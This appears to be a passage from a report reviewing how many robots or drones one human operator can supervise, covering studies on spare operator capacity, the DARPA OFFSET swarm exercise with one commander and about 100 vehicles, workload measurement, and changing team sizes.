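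Crandall and Cummings report that measures from only two of the three classes did not give adequate predictions. Measures from all three gave reasonably good ones, but only when the model included the variation in people's and robots' behaviour as well as the averages.

### Leaving operators some spare capacity

Whetten and colleagues argue that operators may be more effective below their maximum. They also tested eight people working alone and eight pairs on a harder task than the bomb search described earlier. Each person or pair had six robots to search for bombs and eight to sweep for mines. They also had to answer a simulated commander's questions, which arrived every 12 or 13 seconds among irrelevant messages.

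People in pairs each operated more than 35 per cent fewer robots than people working alone. They answered 42 per cent more questions and reported 27 per cent less time pressure. Three quarters of those working alone felt at least somewhat unsuccessful, while nearly 69 per cent of those in pairs rated their success as satisfactory or better.

Pairs found an average of 30.5 mines, against 28 for a person working alone, so Whetten and colleagues are right that performance did not decline if it is measured by each pair's total. The number per person fell to 15.25. Most of the mines lay near the entrances to buildings and the rest were scattered, so each additional mine was harder to find and less important. The pairs may have had spare capacity but little use for it in this task.

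The researchers therefore used a simulation to study how spare time might help. An operator at full capacity returns to each robot just as its performance reaches the minimum. An operator with spare time can return earlier and keep performance higher. The simulated operator could run at most ten robots, but total performance was highest with about five. Two operators with five robots each did better than one operator with ten, even after a 20 per cent deduction for communication.

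The size of this benefit depends heavily on the simulation's settings. A fully loaded operator raised each robot to only a tenth of its maximum performance before leaving it, so the robots averaged about 5 per cent and had much room to improve. If ten robots already averaged 60 per cent, their total output would equal that of six robots at maximum performance, and cutting the team to five would reduce it. Whetten and colleagues acknowledge that the best amount of spare capacity depends on the model's assumptions.

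The general advice to leave some slack is better supported than the figure of 50 per cent. It fits the evidence, mentioned earlier, that performance drops once people are busy more than 70 per cent of the time. An operator also needs spare time for unusual events, which a fan-out based on average times leaves out.

Another way to create slack is to let several people share the vehicles. *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios* (Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson, 2023) describes a shift towards this arrangement for small uncrewed aircraft and notes that many questions remain about how the operators would interact. Multiplying one person's fan-out by the number of operators is unlikely to give the team's fan-out. In Whetten and colleagues' bomb search, two operators kept only about a quarter more robots active than one did, though they had just six robots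 to share.

### One commander with about 100 vehicles

In *Provocation*, Hancock, Mouloua and colleagues (2007) question the search for an ideal ratio of aircraft to operators. They prefer one aircraft per operator and expect the pressure for higher ratios to lead to overload and confused responses. The OFFSET programme, run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), later tried ratios far above any in the laboratory studies.

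Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, with a plain yes. They studied two commanders who took turns at the final exercise, held at an urban training site at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The vehicles had to search buildings, gather intelligence and deal with simulated enemies. Printed tags stood in for people, explosives and other objects, so recognising them was easier than it would be in a real operation.

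The commander worked in virtual reality above a three-dimensional map, out of sight of the vehicles. The team wrote a plan before each mission. The commander loaded it, started its phases and added orders as needed, such as surveying a particular building. Software usually chose the vehicles for an order, and each vehicle found its own route. Aircraft flew home by themselves when they had finished. Other people watched for safety, changed batteries and ran the software that passed on the orders. The commander could step in when vehicles blocked each other, for example by nudging one to make it look for a new route.

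The figure of 100 is not a fan-out in Olsen and Wood's sense. On the day official visitors watched, the commander had 91 real vehicles available and used 74 of them at some point in the first 35 minutes. The team then added 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander went on to deploy 103 different vehicles, real and simulated. They were not all active at once, and simulated enemies disabled many of them early on. The next day, the same commander had more than 100 vehicles on tasks at the same time, but all were simulated.

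### How the researchers measured the commanders' workload

Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise in the room. Software combined these into a workload score every five seconds, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload. The headset could not be combined with the team's eye tracker, so the researchers filled in visual workload with an average from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. That is a large gap, because the commander's job was mainly visual. The noise meter also failed during every shift, so the researchers replaced the bad readings with random values based on the good ones.

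Of the 12,181 usable scores, 377 indicated overload, which is 3.1 per cent, though Adams and colleagues report 3.2. During the visitors' 35 minutes, 16 per cent of scores indicated overload. Stress probably raised some scores, because they depended partly on heart rate. One estimate of physical workload reached the overload range just as the mission began, when the commander had done little physical work but reported high stress.

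Overload depended on more than the number of vehicles. One commander's scores indicated overload 9.5 per cent of the time with 26 simulated vehicles, but only 0.5 per cent three days later with about 90 real ones. The comparison is rough because speech data were missing on the earlier day. The longest period of overload in the exercise, 4 minutes and 15 seconds, came while the other commander was trying to get orders through to 30 simulated vehicles over a failing communications network.

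Both commanders said choosing individual vehicles by hand increased their workload. One said that without automatic selection, they could not divide their attention or think about higher-level tasks. At one point the software was assigning real and simulated vehicles to the same orders, so the commander on duty had to pick out only the simulated ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew.

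These accounts help reconcile the field and laboratory results. People in the maze and search experiments set goals for robots one at a time and did best with about four to eight. The OFFSET commanders mostly gave orders to groups. A laboratory figure would poorly predict how large a swarm they could run, but it might indicate how many vehicles they could handle when group control failed. Adams and colleagues did not test this.

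The exercise weakens Hancock and colleagues' general prediction that high ratios lead to overload, at least for highly autonomous vehicles. But it can't establish a capacity for operators in general. Both commanders had worked on the system since 2017 and usually used it for three to eight hours a week. The study didn't compare swarm sizes under controlled conditions, and it measured workload more than mission results. In an Oregon State University announcement, Adams called the work a first step towards the data that large delivery fleets would need, not a final solution.

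Both the operator and the launch area could limit performance. Brown (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, examined the difficulty of launching 250 vehicles from a small area. The vehicles needed room because satellite positioning was inaccurate, and crowding could block them from starting their tasks. Performance in such a system might plateau because of the launch area even if the commander had time to spare.

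### When the number of robots changes

A capacity measured with a fixed team may not apply just after robots join or leave. Hunt and colleagues tested this with 34 people in two online studies. Participants watched seven-second clips of coloured drones flying as a flock, with one drone disappearing during each clip. They had to report the missing drone's colour and then rate their workload from 1 to 7.

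The first study used 4 to 20 drones and changed the number by two or not at all between clips. After an increase, people generally rated their workload the same as or lower than after no change, and after a decrease they rated it the same or higher. For example, a clip with ten drones tended to feel easier after one with eight than after one with twelve. Changes of this size had little effect on accuracy.

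The second study used 8 to 24 drones and larger changes in their number. The workload pattern persisted with changes of four but disappeared with changes of eight or more. But accuracy fell after large increases and improved after large decreases. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large change makes people start afresh, which removes the effect of their earlier workload.

The evidence for such a reset is fairly weak. The paper gives no significance tests for these comparisons. The results fit one version of its hypothesis, that large changes override the effects of small ones, but the ratings showed the opposite of another version, that larger changes move workload further from its usual level. People may also have based each rating partly on the previous one, which would produce the same pattern after small changes without any lasting mental load.

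Nobody in the studies controlled a drone, so the studies don't show how many drones a person could control. But they give designers a reason to test changes in team size as well as fixed sizes. An operator who copes with twenty drones after building up to that number might do worse if twelve arrive at once from another operator.

### Decisions that one number can support

A single capacity number is enough to compare two interfaces or two types of robot on the same task, as long as similar people use both and the difference is larger than the likely error. It can help a designer choose which team sizes to test. It can rule out a plan that needs several times the attention an operator has, if the interactions counted in the estimate are necessary. Designers should not use it to set the crew size for a dangerous mission or apply it to a new task without further testing.

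Anyone who publishes a capacity number should report these details with it:

- whether it counts active robots, marks a performance plateau or meets a fixed standard
- which team sizes the researchers tested, and how much worse the sizes on either side performed
- what a lost robot or missed target cost, and at what cost the best size would change
- who the operators were, how much training they had and how widely their results varied
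- how long the worst waits lasted
- whether operators directed robots singly or in groups, and what work other staff did

In Crandall and Cummings's first maze experiment, twelve people, mostly students, scored best with four to six robots. They chose each robot's goal themselves in eight-minute missions, and each lost robot cancelled out one collected object in their score.
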